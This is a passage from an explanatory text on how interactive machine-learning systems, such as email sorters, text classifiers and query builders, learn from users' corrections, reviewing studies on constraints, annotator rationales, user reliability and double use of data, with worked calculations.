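None of these studies followed people correcting their own models. The participants were students or paid online workers, and the tasks took from a few minutes to about 40 minutes. They had no use for the finished model, which might have made them careless, but they had instructions, practice and a reason to concentrate. The face experiments offered a £10 bonus to three people drawn from those who got five randomly chosen images right. Alice is correcting her own sorter, but she does it between meetings and without a bonus, so her error rate could be higher or lower than theirs.

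### What people leave out

The face experiments could not measure how often people leave something out of their feedback, because each picture contained one face and one box. Workers in Ghai and colleagues' study had more to comment on. Those who saw explanations made 258 optional comments in 480 trials. About 45% of these comments contained too little information to use, often because they only agreed or disagreed. This leaves 142 usable comments, fewer than one for every three trials.

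The display also limited what participants commented on, because it showed only the five features that had contributed most to each prediction, plus the base chance of a high income. Only one participant asked for a feature that wasn't shown. Yet without an explanation, most workers commented on the person's job, even when the model relied more on something else. An explanation therefore helps people notice faults they would otherwise miss, as long as it shows those faults. More careful users would overlook fewer of the faults on the screen, but they would still miss those the display leaves out.

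### Faults that never reach the screen

Feedback can also miss whole items. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, argue that a learner that chooses its own questions can make users think it works better than it does. Suppose Alice's sorter is certain that every message containing "Monday" belongs in Project. It will misfile invitations to Monday hockey games, but it won't ask her about them because it asks only about messages it is unsure of. Alice sees sensible explanations for borderline messages and corrects a few of them. She may answer every question correctly and still conclude, wrongly, that the sorter works well.

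Popordanoska and colleagues call this effect narrative bias. In their experiments, they measured it as

narrative bias = score on the items shown − score on the test data

where the score, known as F1, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A positive value means that the items shown make the model look better than it is.

In an artificial data set, 100 red points formed 25 small clusters among 941 blue points. A learner that asked about its most uncertain points kept returning to the edges of the red clusters it had already found. After 140 questions, it still had not asked about the other clusters, where its predictions were confident but wrong. Its average score over the experiment was 0.52, but the points it selected gave an estimate 0.34 higher.

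In 12 of 15 standard data sets, the bias went the other way, with the same strategy making the model look worse than it was. This makes sense because the learner asks about hard cases. Popordanoska and colleagues then flipped the labels of whole clusters in each data set and penalized mistakes there heavily. In all 15 altered data sets, the strategy made the model look better than it was. The experiments show that narrative bias can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers had to plant the faults that caused it.

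Their remedy is to let the user choose the examples, guided by a summary of the whole model. The summary is usually 5 to 30 rules. The user looks for a bad rule and supplies an example that it gets wrong. For a model that predicts whether hepatitis patients survive, one rule predicted death for patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 with a blood measurement above 73. A doctor could reject such a rule without waiting for the learner to ask about a patient it gets wrong. Alice could do the same with "if the message contains 'Monday', put it in Project". But reading a list of rules takes more effort than judging one message, and a short list only approximates the model.

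Popordanoska and colleagues tested this idea with simulated users, some of them inattentive. The program chose rule i with probability

P(rule i) = exp(θ·m_i) / Σ_j exp(θ·m_j)

where m_i is 1 minus the rule's score, so worse rules have a higher m, and θ represents attention. To see what θ does, take two rules with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. At θ = 100, the simulated user practically always picks the worse one. At θ = 10 it does so 88% of the time, and at θ = 1 only 55%.

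With the longer lists in the experiments, the attentive user (θ = 100) found the worst rule about 90% of the time, and the less attentive one (θ = 10) found it between 50 and 80% of the time. Inattention made little difference to the learner's score on two of the three data sets reported. The score rose on the third, but on that data set even randomly chosen examples worked better than the attentive user's.

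These simulated users were only mildly noisy. They sometimes overlooked the worst rule, but whenever the model had made a mistake, they found one and always labelled it correctly. The results suggest that feedback can help even when users miss the most serious fault, but the results don't show what happens when a user rejects a sound rule or gives the wrong answer, as the students did in about a fifth of their corrections.

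## Why can a few well-meant corrections make a model worse?

Corrections can make a model less accurate even when the person giving them is right. After the Enron study, Stumpf and colleagues gave the 13 students' suggestions to two new learning algorithms. Compared with using the corrected folders alone, one algorithm lowered average accuracy and the other raised it. Both received the same suggestions, so the difference came from how each algorithm used them.

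Both algorithms built on naive Bayes and used only the requests for different words or different word weights. Stumpf and colleagues left out the Resumé and Bankrupt folders, which held too few messages to test properly. That left 50 messages for the initial training, 11 for the students' feedback and 371 for measuring accuracy.

### Corrections as constraints

Naive Bayes normally sets its word probabilities to fit the training messages as closely as possible. In Experiment 2 of the 2009 paper it still did so, but only within limits that came from the students' suggestions:

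- If a student removed a word or lowered its weight, the program deleted the word from the classifier altogether.
- If a student raised a word's weight, the word had to be more common in the chosen folder than in the others, so that log [P(word | folder) / P(word | other folders)] > δ.
- A raised word also had to be a better sign of the folder than each of the ten most informative words that the student had not chosen, so that P(folder | chosen word) > P(folder | other word) + θ.

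A *hard constraint* is a correction that the model must satisfy, and a *soft constraint* is one that other evidence can outweigh. Stumpf and colleagues call the deletions hard and the other two types of correction soft, because lowering δ and θ loosens those two. But even with δ and θ at zero, the program had to satisfy the inequalities, regardless of the training messages. Values from 0 to 0.8 gave nearly the same accuracy.

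These rules may also go beyond what the user meant by a correction. If Alice lowers "Monday" a little, the first rule deletes it. If she raises "hockey" for the sports folder, the third rule makes "hockey" a better sign of sports than "puck" and nine other words, which she never claimed.

The constraints lowered average accuracy by about 5 percentage points with students' suggestions on keyword explanations, and by about 3 points with suggestions on similarity explanations. Stumpf and colleagues give three reasons. Students tended to pick the most obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which the classifier had already learned. Some students changed so few of the words the classifier used that its decisions stayed the same. And some constraints pushed the classifier's probabilities to worse values than it would have reached without them. Only the last reason explains a loss, while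 the first two explain why there was so little gain to offset it. The paper doesn't report results for each type of constraint, so the deletions may also have done some of the harm.

Stumpf and colleagues found it very difficult to set the right strength for the constraints. They point out that weak constraints have almost no effect on the classifier, while strong ones make it follow poor suggestions too closely.

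### Letting the user's words choose the examples

In Experiment 3, the same suggestions went into an algorithm that Stumpf and colleagues call user co-training. It adapts co-training, an established way to learn from messages that nobody has sorted yet. In the standard method, two classifiers look at different parts of each message, for example one at the addresses and the other at the words. When one of them is confident about a message, the program adds that message to the training data with the predicted folder as its label. User co-training replaces one of the two classifiers with a simple stand-in for the user:

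1. For each folder, the program collects the words that the user marked as important in messages she put there.
2. For each unsorted message, it counts how many of a folder's words appear and multiplies the count by naive Bayes's confidence in that folder. This gives the folder's score.
3. It subtracts the second-highest folder score from the highest. A large gap means that the message clearly belongs in one folder.
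4. It adds the ten messages with the largest gaps to the training data, labelled with their highest-scoring folders.
5. Naive Bayes trains on the enlarged set.

Suppose Alice has marked "hockey", "puck" and "pool" for Sports and "deadline" for Project. An unsorted message mentions the deadline for the hockey pool, so it contains two sports words and one project word. If naive Bayes has a confidence of 0.5 in each folder, the scores are 1.0 for Sports and 0.5 for Project, a gap of 0.5. If few messages have a larger gap, this one becomes a training example for Sports.

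Here the system uses Alice's words to select whole messages rather than to set weights directly, so naive Bayes also learns about words she never mentioned. This avoids the problem of corrections that affect too few words, but one badly chosen word can add several wrongly labelled messages to a training set of about 60.

The table gives the percentage of messages that each method filed correctly. The constraint results are for δ = θ = 0.

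| Suggestions used | Corrected folders only | Constraints | User co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, average of 13 students | 64 | 59 | 77 |
| Keyword, student 1 | 44 | 79 | 71 |
| Keyword, student 4 | 44 | 29 | 72 |
| Keyword, student 9 | 65 | 29 | 51 |
| Similarity, average of 12 students | 64 | 61 | 68 |
| Similarity, student 8 | 65 | 74 | 30 |

User co-training did better than training on the corrected folders alone for 11 of the 13 students who made keyword suggestions, a highly significant improvement, and for seven of the 12 who made similarity suggestions, which was not significant. Standard co-training, which ignored the suggestions, did slightly worse than training on the corrected folders alone, so the benefit came from the students' suggestions. Students whose corrected folders had produced a poor classifier gained the most.

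The averages are less impressive when compared with a trivial rule. Of the 371 test messages, 283 were Personal, so a program that filed everything there would have scored 76%, about the same as user co-training with keyword suggestions. Filing everything in Enron News would have scored 24%. Three students' keyword constraints produced accuracies of 29 or 30%, which suggests that their classifiers were sending almost everything to Enron News. User co-training was also tested on the same unsorted messages it learned from, though it never saw their true folders. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well the method sorts a backlog than of how well it would file new mail.

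User co-training reduced accuracy by more than a marginal amount for four students, and Stumpf and colleagues found no pattern that explained why. They suggest that human error may have got into the model, and that a learner could estimate how reliable a user is and give doubtful suggestions less influence. But carelessness can't fully explain the losses, because all four students' suggestions on the other form of explanation raised accuracy. Student 8's similarity suggestions raised accuracy when applied as constraints but cut it by more than half in co-training. Whether a correction does harm evidently depends on the algorithm and the data as well as on how sensible the correction is.

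Accuracy also varied widely with the corrected folders alone. It took only three values, 44, 65 and 82%, and student 1 got the lowest with keyword explanations and the highest with similarity explanations. This is probably because the two sessions used different messages. If so, the choice of a handful of messages could nearly double this classifier's accuracy before it used anyone's suggestions.

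### Forty minutes with a live sorter

The students in these two experiments never saw what effect their suggestions had, so the research group put user co-training into a working email program called E-mazing. *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* describes how Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues tested the program in 2008 with 43 students who had no computer science background. Data corruption left usable logs from only 30 of them. The program started with 50 Enron messages, ten in each of five folders. Participants had 40 minutes to work through another 50, and a further 1,051 served as the test set.

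For each message, E-mazing displayed the ten words that counted most towards the predicted folder. Participants could add words, delete them or vote to increase their weight, and could correct the folder. The program then updated its predictions for the whole inbox. On average, each participant added 38 words, deleted 38 and changed 40 weights. Together, these small corrections far outnumbered the 50 messages the model had started with.

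Participants agreed with the mailboxes' original owners on only 64.2% of the folders they assigned. To separate the effect of these errors from the effect of the word changes, Stumpf and colleagues trained three versions of the classifier for each participant:

- The baseline learned from the messages the participant had handled, with the owners' folders as labels.
- The folder version learned from the same messages with the participant's folders.
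- The rich version learned from the participant's folders and all the word changes.

After participants had worked for 40 minutes, the rich version was more accurate than the baseline for 60% of them, but the differences ranged from a fall of 46% to a rise of 54%. Wrong folders cannot account for this range, because the folder version contained the same wrong folders and the rich version still differed from it by −47% to +45%, again being more accurate in 60% of cases. The word changes themselves could therefore make a classifier much better or much worse.

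Participants who took longer between messages or changed more folder assignments tended to end up with a more accurate classifier. Changing the folder switched the display to the important words for the new folder, so the participants who did this more may have learned which words were distinctive. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that more careful feedback was more effective. But the relationships were only moderately significant, and participants weren't assigned to work slowly, so working slowly may not have caused the higher accuracy.

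Other personalised systems have had the same problem. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky studied a news service that let readers edit their interest profiles, and concluded that such editing "should be used with caution".

### The unstable start and the "wall of red"

Stumpf and colleagues had expected feedback to help most at the beginning, when the learner has few examples. To examine this early stage, they took one participant's baseline classifier and added training messages one at a time, all labeled with the owners' folders. Accuracy fluctuated wildly until the classifier had about 70 messages, then improved steadily. The classifier correctly filed many of the messages in the Systems folder after 50 training messages, but almost none of them after the 51st was added.

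The same thing happened in every participant's classifier. No user had made a mistake, since every label was the owner's own. Participants were making their corrections while the classifiers had so little data that a single new example could change the boundaries between folders.

Participants could see the effects of their corrections because E-mazing highlighted a message in red whenever its predicted folder changed. Early on, one correction could turn most or all of the inbox red, an effect the researchers called the "wall of red". Twelve of the 43 participants complained about it. One wrote, "A small change swung most of the inbox emails to a given folder." Another described the work as "1 step forward, 2 steps back at times".

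Yet 16 participants complained that the system learned too little, and one of them said it had not carried out some commands. Both complaints can be true of the same classifier, because feedback on a word that appears all over the inbox affects many messages at once, while feedback on a rare word, or one the classifier already weighs heavily, may change nothing the user can see.

### What one correction does to the numbers

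A small calculation shows how a single word can have such a large effect. It uses the version of naive Bayes that counts how often each word occurs in a folder. The probability of a word in a folder is

P(word | folder) = (occurrences of the word + 1) / (total words in the folder + 10)

where 10 is the number of different words in the vocabulary. The added 1, called smoothing, prevents a word that has never occurred in a folder from getting a probability of zero.

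Folders A and B each contain 40 words in total, and the word "pool" occurs once in each. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (40 + 10) = 0.04 in both, so the ratio between them is 1 and the word says nothing about where a message belongs. Now the user says that "pool" is important for A. One way to carry this out is to add *pseudo-counts*, imaginary observations that represent the user's correction. With 20 of them, the probability of "pool" in A becomes

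(1 + 20 + 1) / (40 + 20 + 10) = 22 / 70 = 0.314

and the ratio rises from 1 to 7.9. Any message that contains "pool" once gets this boost towards A, and it moves there if B's lead was small enough.

The correction also affects messages that do not contain the word. The 20 imaginary words raise the bottom of the fraction for A from 50 to 70, so the probability of every other word in A falls to 50/70, or 0.71, of what it was. If a message has five other words and no "pool", its odds of belonging in A are multiplied by 0.71 five times, which leaves 19% of the original odds. Even if a message does contain "pool", having seven other words as well makes its odds of A fall by about a quarter, although the user meant to raise them.

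The second column below repeats the calculation for folders with ten times as much text and the same 20 pseudo-counts.

| Effect of the correction | 40 words per folder | 400 words per folder |
|---|---|---|
| Real occurrences of "pool" in each folder | 1 | 10 |
| Ratio for "pool", A to B | 1 → 7.9 | 1 → 2.7 |
| Every other word's probability in A | × 0.71 | × 0.95 |
| Odds of A for "pool" plus three other words | × 2.9 | × 2.3 |
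| Odds of A for five other words without "pool" | × 0.19 | × 0.79 |

Correcting one word can affect many messages because the model stores one probability for each word in each folder and uses it for every message. The effect is larger when data is scarce because the correction is added to the evidence already there. Twenty imaginary occurrences, or pseudo-counts, multiply a count of one by 21 but only triple a count of ten. A learner could make the number of pseudo-counts depend on how much data it has, which is one of several ways to treat a correction as evidence.

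The other words' probabilities fall only in models that count words. The classifiers in the 2009 experiments recorded only whether a word was present, so changing one word's probability doesn't have to change the others. A correction still affected every message in which the classifier used that word.

### When one folder takes over the inbox

A good correction can also do harm when folders differ in size, as real ones usually do. In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) watched 11 pairs of students correct an email sorter by dragging a bar up or down for each word. Each of its five folders started with 20 messages. Some pairs worked on one folder at a time, which seems sensible, but once a folder had received many more messages than the rest, the sorter began to send most of the inbox there. Kulesza and colleagues call this the popularity effect.

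A few corrections can make the sorter worse because it learns the large folder accurately and the small folders poorly. With few examples of a small folder, the sorter treats incidental details of those examples as requirements (overfitting), and files a new message there only if it matches them very closely. If the user then corrects a word in one of the small folders, the requirements may become narrower still. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) reports that a few changes, though valid, sometimes wrongly moved dozens of messages into the large folder.

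The calculation above gives a rough idea of the imbalance. If A has 40 words and B has 400, adding 20 pseudo-counts for one word cuts the probability of every other word by 29% in A but only 5% in B. Correcting a small folder can therefore push its other messages towards the large one. More training data for the small folders would help, but Kulesza and colleagues note that many real folders never receive much mail, and that mail tends to come in bursts about a few subjects.

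Their sorter was also built to respond strongly to corrections. In E-mazing, the algorithm had combined the user's weight with its own, which frustrated people when the result differed from what they had asked for. The new sorter set each weight almost exactly where the user dragged it. Changing one weight among about 6,000 might still have had no visible effect, so the program also added the message being corrected to its training data, under the folder the user wanted. These choices make a correction more satisfying to give but also more damaging when it generalises badly.

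Users had little chance of predicting that a correction would make the model worse. Kulesza and colleagues found that the pairs got stuck an average of 29 times per session. In 41% of cases they did not know which word or message to change, and in another 29% they did not understand how a change would affect, or had affected, the rest of the system. The pair who tried "resume" and then wondered about "university" had no way to tell whether changing either word would move one message or thirty. Even a program that could calculate how each possible change would affect the current inbox could not determine which would work best for future mail.

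Word corrections can still be useful. Das, Moore and Wong (2012) later used a different algorithm, locally weighted logistic regression, to learn from the words that end users associated with each category. They concluded that such feedback was a viable and effective way for people to improve the learning algorithm in their own applications.

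## How can a learner treat a correction as evidence and not as an order?

In the Enron experiments, the constraints that lowered accuracy applied regardless of the training messages. A learner can instead estimate how likely a correction is to be right and combine the correction with the data, so that enough contrary data outweighs it.

### A user who is right 85% of the time

Suppose Alice tells the sorter that the word "pool" matters for choosing a folder. Beforehand, the sorter gives this a probability of 0.5. It also assumes that she is right about 85% of words, both those that matter and those that don't. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then works on the odds:

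odds after = odds before × P(evidence | word matters) / P(evidence | word does not matter)

The odds that the word matters start at 1. Alice's statement multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, which gives a probability of 0.85. If the training messages are four times as likely when the word does not matter, the odds then fall to 5.67/4 = 1.42, a probability of 0.59. Without Alice's statement, the same messages would have lowered the probability to 0.20.

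The result depends on how reliable the learner assumes the user to be.

| Assumed reliability | After the correction | After data that is 4 times likelier if the word does not matter | Strength of data needed to outweigh the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Any |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.37 | More than 2.3 times likelier |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.59 | More than 5.7 times likelier |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 | More than 19 times likelier |
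| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No amount is enough |

A hard constraint is the bottom row, where the learner assumes that the user is never wrong.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, built this calculation into a linear model for problems with many features and few examples. Each feature j has an indicator γ_j, which is 1 if the feature is relevant and 0 if its weight is exactly zero. The user's answer f_j is also 1 or 0, and π is the assumed reliability:

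P(f_j = 1 | γ_j = 1) = π and P(f_j = 1 | γ_j = 0) = 1 − π

The program asks first about the features where an answer should change its predictions most. In simulations with ten training examples, ten relevant features and π set to 0.95, this order reduced the error much faster than asking at random. With 200 features in total, the error was still high after 50 answers to random questions. In another simulation, the error on the training examples rose with each answer while the error on new examples fell, evidently because the answers were counteracting accidental patterns in a tiny data set.

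The model treats a user's mistakes as independent. If Alice rejects every colleague's name for the same mistaken reason, the model cannot detect the pattern and needs separate contrary data for each name. Somebody also has to choose π. About 79% of the Enron students' folder corrections were right, but that is weak evidence of how often people are right about words.

### Highlighted phrases as margins

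In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used 1,800 film reviews in which an annotator had highlighted rationales, the phrases that supported each review's positive or negative verdict. They assumed only that a review should look less clearly positive or negative without one of these phrases, so for each phrase they made a contrast copy of the review with that phrase deleted.

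Their classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. Here x_i is a review, y_i is +1 or −1 for its verdict, v_ij is the copy without phrase j, and w holds the word weights. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i + C_contrast Σ ξ_ij

subject to

y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i

y_i (w·x_i − w·v_ij) ≥ μ(1 − ξ_ij)

The first constraint requires the classifier to give the right verdict. The second requires that deleting the phrase lower the score for that verdict by at least μ. The slack terms ξ are zero or more and let the classifier miss either target in exchange for a penalty.

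If Alice highlights "hockey" in a sports message and μ is 1, deleting the word should lower the Sports score by 1. Suppose the other messages support a drop of only 0.4. The slack is then 0.6, and the sorter incurs a penalty of 0.6 × C_contrast for ignoring part of her advice. This penalty is small when C_contrast is low, but an extremely high C_contrast effectively forces the sorter to follow her advice. Words she left unmarked appear in no contrast constraint, so the method doesn't treat an omission as disapproval.

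Zaidan and colleagues chose μ and both penalty weights by testing on held-out training reviews. With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7%. Keeping a random share of the highlights in every review worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in the same share of reviews. The method therefore works well even when some highlights are missing.

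The experiment is weaker evidence about wrong marks, because the annotator was one of the researchers and knew the correct verdicts. In a separate comparison, four annotators differed mainly in how much they left out. The least thorough marked about five phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. Counting partial overlaps, the most thorough annotator marked 91% of the least thorough one's phrases, while the least thorough marked only 40% of the most thorough one's.

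A classifier trained only on the text an annotator had highlighted did significantly worse than one trained on whole reviews with no highlights. The unmarked text contained useful evidence that the annotator had not pointed out, so treating the highlights as an order to ignore the rest would have been a mistake.

### A model of the person with the highlighter

People highlight whole phrases, including words that give no evidence about the label. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) handled this by training a second model to predict which words an annotator would highlight. They assumed that annotators favour words that support the label, avoid words that support the opposite label, and have habits about where they start and end a highlight.

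The classifier's weights are θ, the annotator's habits are φ, and r_i is the mask, the record of which words in review i were highlighted. Training maximises

Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i) + C Σ log p_φ(r_i | x_i, y_i, θ) − penalties for large θ and φ

The first term rewards correct verdicts and the second rewards correct predictions of the highlights. The second term also depends on θ, so the learner can predict the highlights better by giving more weight to words the annotator repeatedly highlights. In one positive review, a weight of 0.13 for "succeeds" made the odds of highlighting it seven times those of a neutral word.

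Zaidan and Eisner deliberately restricted what φ could represent. It could learn that an annotator tends to end highlights at a full stop, which explains why an uninformative word at the end of a phrase was highlighted. They kept it from learning that an annotator likes to highlight "great", because that would have predicted the highlights without teaching the classifier anything about the word.

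The learner needed the factor C because a hundred reviews contain only 100 verdicts but about 74,000 words, each either highlighted or not. Without C, the learner prioritized fitting the highlights over fitting the verdicts, and accuracy fell noticeably. Typical values of C were between 1/300 and 1/50. Even a soft correction can overwhelm the labels if each marked or unmarked word counts as a full piece of evidence.

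The table gives the percentage of test reviews classified correctly after training on 100 reviews. The two methods started from slightly different classifiers, so each has its own baseline.

| Annotator | Baseline for the annotator model | Annotator model | Baseline for margins | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 71 | 76 | 72 | 75 |
| A3 | 73 | 76 | 72 | 73 |
| A4 | 71 | 77 | 72 | 74 |
| A5 | 70 | 74 | 70 | 72 |

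The test set had 200 reviews, so one percentage point is two reviews, and the gaps between the methods are small. Larger training sets from A0 also favoured the annotator model, though not always significantly.

People's highlighting habits differed enough to affect accuracy. A3's highlights produced 76% accuracy with a model of A3's own habits but 73% with a model of A0's, the same as with no highlights. A sorter would therefore do best to learn how Alice marks text before interpreting her marks, provided she has marked enough text to learn from.

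The 2010 paper *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification*, however, reports that rationales produced by a program helped as much as human ones. Some of the gain on film reviews may therefore come from general knowledge about praise and criticism, which a program can find without human input. Such knowledge would not help with facts only Alice knows, such as who runs the sports pool.

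Later methods for neural networks often keep the form of this objective, an ordinary training loss plus a term for disagreement with the person's marks, but they need a different second term because a neural network has no single weight for each word.

### Asking for roughly the right proportions

Highlighting requires a document to read, but Alice might prefer to tell the sorter directly that "puck" goes with hockey. *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (Druck, Mann and McCallum, 2008) turns such statements into targets for a classifier's average predictions. The method assumes that a user knows which class a word suggests, but not the exact percentage of documents containing the word that belong to that class.

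For each word k that the user has assigned to a class, the method looks at all the unlabelled documents containing it. It compares the classifier's average prediction for them, p_θ,k, with a target p̂_k, and maximises

− Σ_k D(p̂_k ‖ p_θ,k) − Σ_j θ_j² / 2σ²

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The last term favours small weights. Druck and colleagues set the target at 90% for the class the user named and divided the remaining 10% among the other classes.

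With two classes, the penalty for "puck" would be as follows.

| Average prediction of hockey for documents with "puck" | Penalty D |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |

Missing the target slightly adds only a small penalty, and being too certain also adds one. The target applies to the average, so a baseball story that mentions a puck can still count as baseball. The preference for small weights also spreads the user's knowledge to other words. If "goal" often appears with "puck", two moderate weights add a smaller penalty than one large one, so "goal" becomes a sign of hockey too.

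Three people tested the method on three two-class tasks. They went through 100 candidate words selected by a topic model, and then up to 100 documents. Labelling words was 3.7 times faster on average than labelling documents, and the final classifiers were 1.0% more accurate. Only 62% of the word labels matched those of a strict simulated user. But Druck and colleagues found that the extra words people labelled were moderately relevant, so the test contained more weak advice than wrong advice.

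The method used no labelled documents, so if a user assigned a word to the wrong class, only the other words and the preference for small weights could counteract the mistake. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data* (Mann and McCallum, 2010) later applied the same kind of target to sequence-labelling models as well as ordinary classifiers.

### What happened with end users' own words

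*End-User Feature Labeling via Locally Weighted Logistic Regression* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that fits a new classifier for each message it files, giving more weight to training messages that resemble it. The words a user labels help determine which training messages count as similar. If a user marks "hockey" for Sports, a new message that mentions hockey counts as closer to the existing sports messages.

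For a new message x and a training message x_i, the influence is

exp(−max(0, d_i)² / k²), where d_i = (1 − cos(x, x_i)) × [1 − s_i + o_i/(M − 1)]

The cosine measures how similar the two messages' words are. The value s_i adds up the words in x that the user marked for x_i's folder, and o_i adds up those she marked only for other folders. M is the number of folders, and k controls how quickly influence falls with distance.

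Suppose Alice has three folders and "hockey" has a value of 0.4 in Bob's new message. A past sports message and a past project message are each at a distance of 0.8 from it, so with k² = 0.5 each has an influence of 0.28. When Alice marks "hockey" for Sports, the distances become 0.48 and 0.96, and the influences become 0.63 and 0.16. The sports message now has about four times the influence of the project message, which still counts. The method assumes that a marked word is evidence of which past messages are relevant, and the labels on those messages still affect the prediction.

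*End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) compared this method with others, using words chosen by 43 people with no background in machine learning. Each person saw 24 labelled newsgroup posts on computers, things for sale, medicine and space, and had 12 minutes to highlight anything that would help a program label future posts. On average they marked 32 features, and 40% were new to the program, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or the pair "cold" and "flu".

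The participants chose less informative features than a simulated user that knew every label. Das and colleagues measured each feature's information gain, or how much it reduces uncertainty about the topic. The average was 0.035 for the participants' features and 0.078 for the simulated user's. The simulated user's top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. The word did indicate medicine in this collection, but a person would have no reason to expect that.

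Even so, the participants' words significantly improved every method that learned only from labelled posts and marked features. Locally weighted regression gained more than the support vector machines. But the best results came from a much simpler method, naive Bayes with extra pseudo-counts for the marked words. Das and colleagues used a small set of labelled posts to tune how much each method relied on the user's words.

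The results changed when the methods could also learn from unlabelled posts. Generalized expectation had done well with the simulated user's words, scoring highest on two of six data sets, but it came last with the participants' words. Das and colleagues attribute this to the version they tested, which did not use the labelled posts and had those words as its only supervision. They also note that nobody had guided the participants towards useful words, whereas a topic model had guided the choice of words in the 2008 test. One of the support vector methods did worse with the participants' words than an ordinary support vector machine did without them. Locally weighted regression improved and scored highest.

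A soft objective therefore protects a learner only if the learner also has independent evidence that can contradict the user. The lack of such evidence most clearly set generalized expectation apart here.

### When users hand the data back

The user's answer may not be independent evidence either. Suppose the sorter shows Alice its estimate that "pool" is probably important, and she agrees mainly because the estimate looks confident. If the sorter counts her agreement as new evidence, it uses the same training messages twice. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) calls this the double use of data. It can cause overfitting, because accidental patterns in those messages count twice.

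Their remedy is to work out what the user must have known beforehand. They assume that she combines her own knowledge with the displayed estimate by Bayes's rule and reports the result. Dividing by the displayed odds then recovers her own contribution:

odds from the user's own knowledge = odds of her answer / odds of the estimate she saw

Daee and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. For one group, the sliders started at the model's estimates. The table shows the formula applied to that group's average answers for two keywords, without the effect of answers about other words.

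| Keyword | Estimate shown | Average answer | Result if the answer counts as new evidence | Result with the user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy this" | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| "heavy" | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

For "buy this", double use makes the model more confident than the participants were. For "heavy", it moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Participants raised the estimate from 0.20 to 0.36, but an independent report of 0.36 would count against the word because it is below 0.5. Under the user model, the same answer supports the word, with odds of 2.25 to 1.

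Of the 48 students and researchers who took part, 45 gave usable answers. The model had 500 reviews for training and 4,649 for testing. The table shows its mean squared error on the test reviews, where lower is better.

| Group | No feedback | Feedback used directly | Feedback with the user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 people whose sliders started at 0 | 1.835 | 1.749 | Not applicable |
| 22 people who saw the model's estimates | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

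The user model increased the benefit of the second group's feedback by more than 40% and improved the predictions for all 22 people. Overall, error still fell by only about 7%.

It's less certain that the method recovered what people knew. Their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the estimates they saw, and the correction reduced this to −0.017. But the answers of people who had not seen the estimates still had a correlation of 0.33 with them, presumably because both they and the model had noticed that words like "great" matter. Removing nearly all of the correlation may therefore remove some real knowledge. Ten of the 22 people also said they had not considered the estimates much. If that's true, the formula subtracts an influence that hardly existed. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that real users are not fully rational and can be prone to anchoring.

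### "Ignore" and "important" in one program

A single interface can accept both orders and evidence. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a program that writes database queries from examples. The user selects some records she wants and some she doesn't, and the program builds a decision tree, a series of questions about the columns that separates the two groups. In the new version, which accompanies the workshop paper *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025), she can also click a column heading to mark the column as "important" or "ignore".

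"Ignore" is a hard constraint because the program removes the column before it builds the tree, so the tree can't use that column whatever the examples are. "Important" is a soft constraint. At each step, the program scores the possible questions by how well they separate the examples, and it multiplies the scores of questions about important columns by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.5, the score of a question about wages would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The program would then choose it over a question about names that scores 0.5, but not over one that scores 0.7.

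The user can also mark a single cell, for example to show that the name "Tom" is not the reason she selected that record. Such a mark is always soft, and its strength depends on the share of marked cells among the records that reach a given point in the tree. One mark among 20 records has little effect at the top of the tree but much more near the bottom, where only two or three records may remain. Dix warns that the program may not always be able to follow these preferences.

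A hard "ignore" is predictable, which matters to people who have seen a program fail to apply their edits. It suits decisions about what a system may use, such as a rule that a hiring query must not use names. But if the user is only guessing that a column is irrelevant, a soft "ignore" would let her examples override the guess if it was wrong.

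## How can a neural network learn from marks that are incomplete or wrong?

A neural network has no single component for the snow in a photograph that could be deleted like a database column. Snow covers different pixels in every photograph, and its influence passes through many weights that also process other features. A user can still paint over the snow to mark it as irrelevant, which gives the learner a mask. To use the mask, the learner has to add either new examples to its training data or a new term to its *loss*, the quantity that training minimises.

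Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a wolf, and its explanation gives relevance scores of 0.8 to the snow, 0.5 to the enclosure fence and 0.3 to the wolf's ear (the numbers are invented). The user marks the snow as irrelevant but overlooks the fence. Her feedback is correct but partial, and the fence's score after further training depends on how the learner treats the parts of the picture she didn't mark.

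### Copies with random snow

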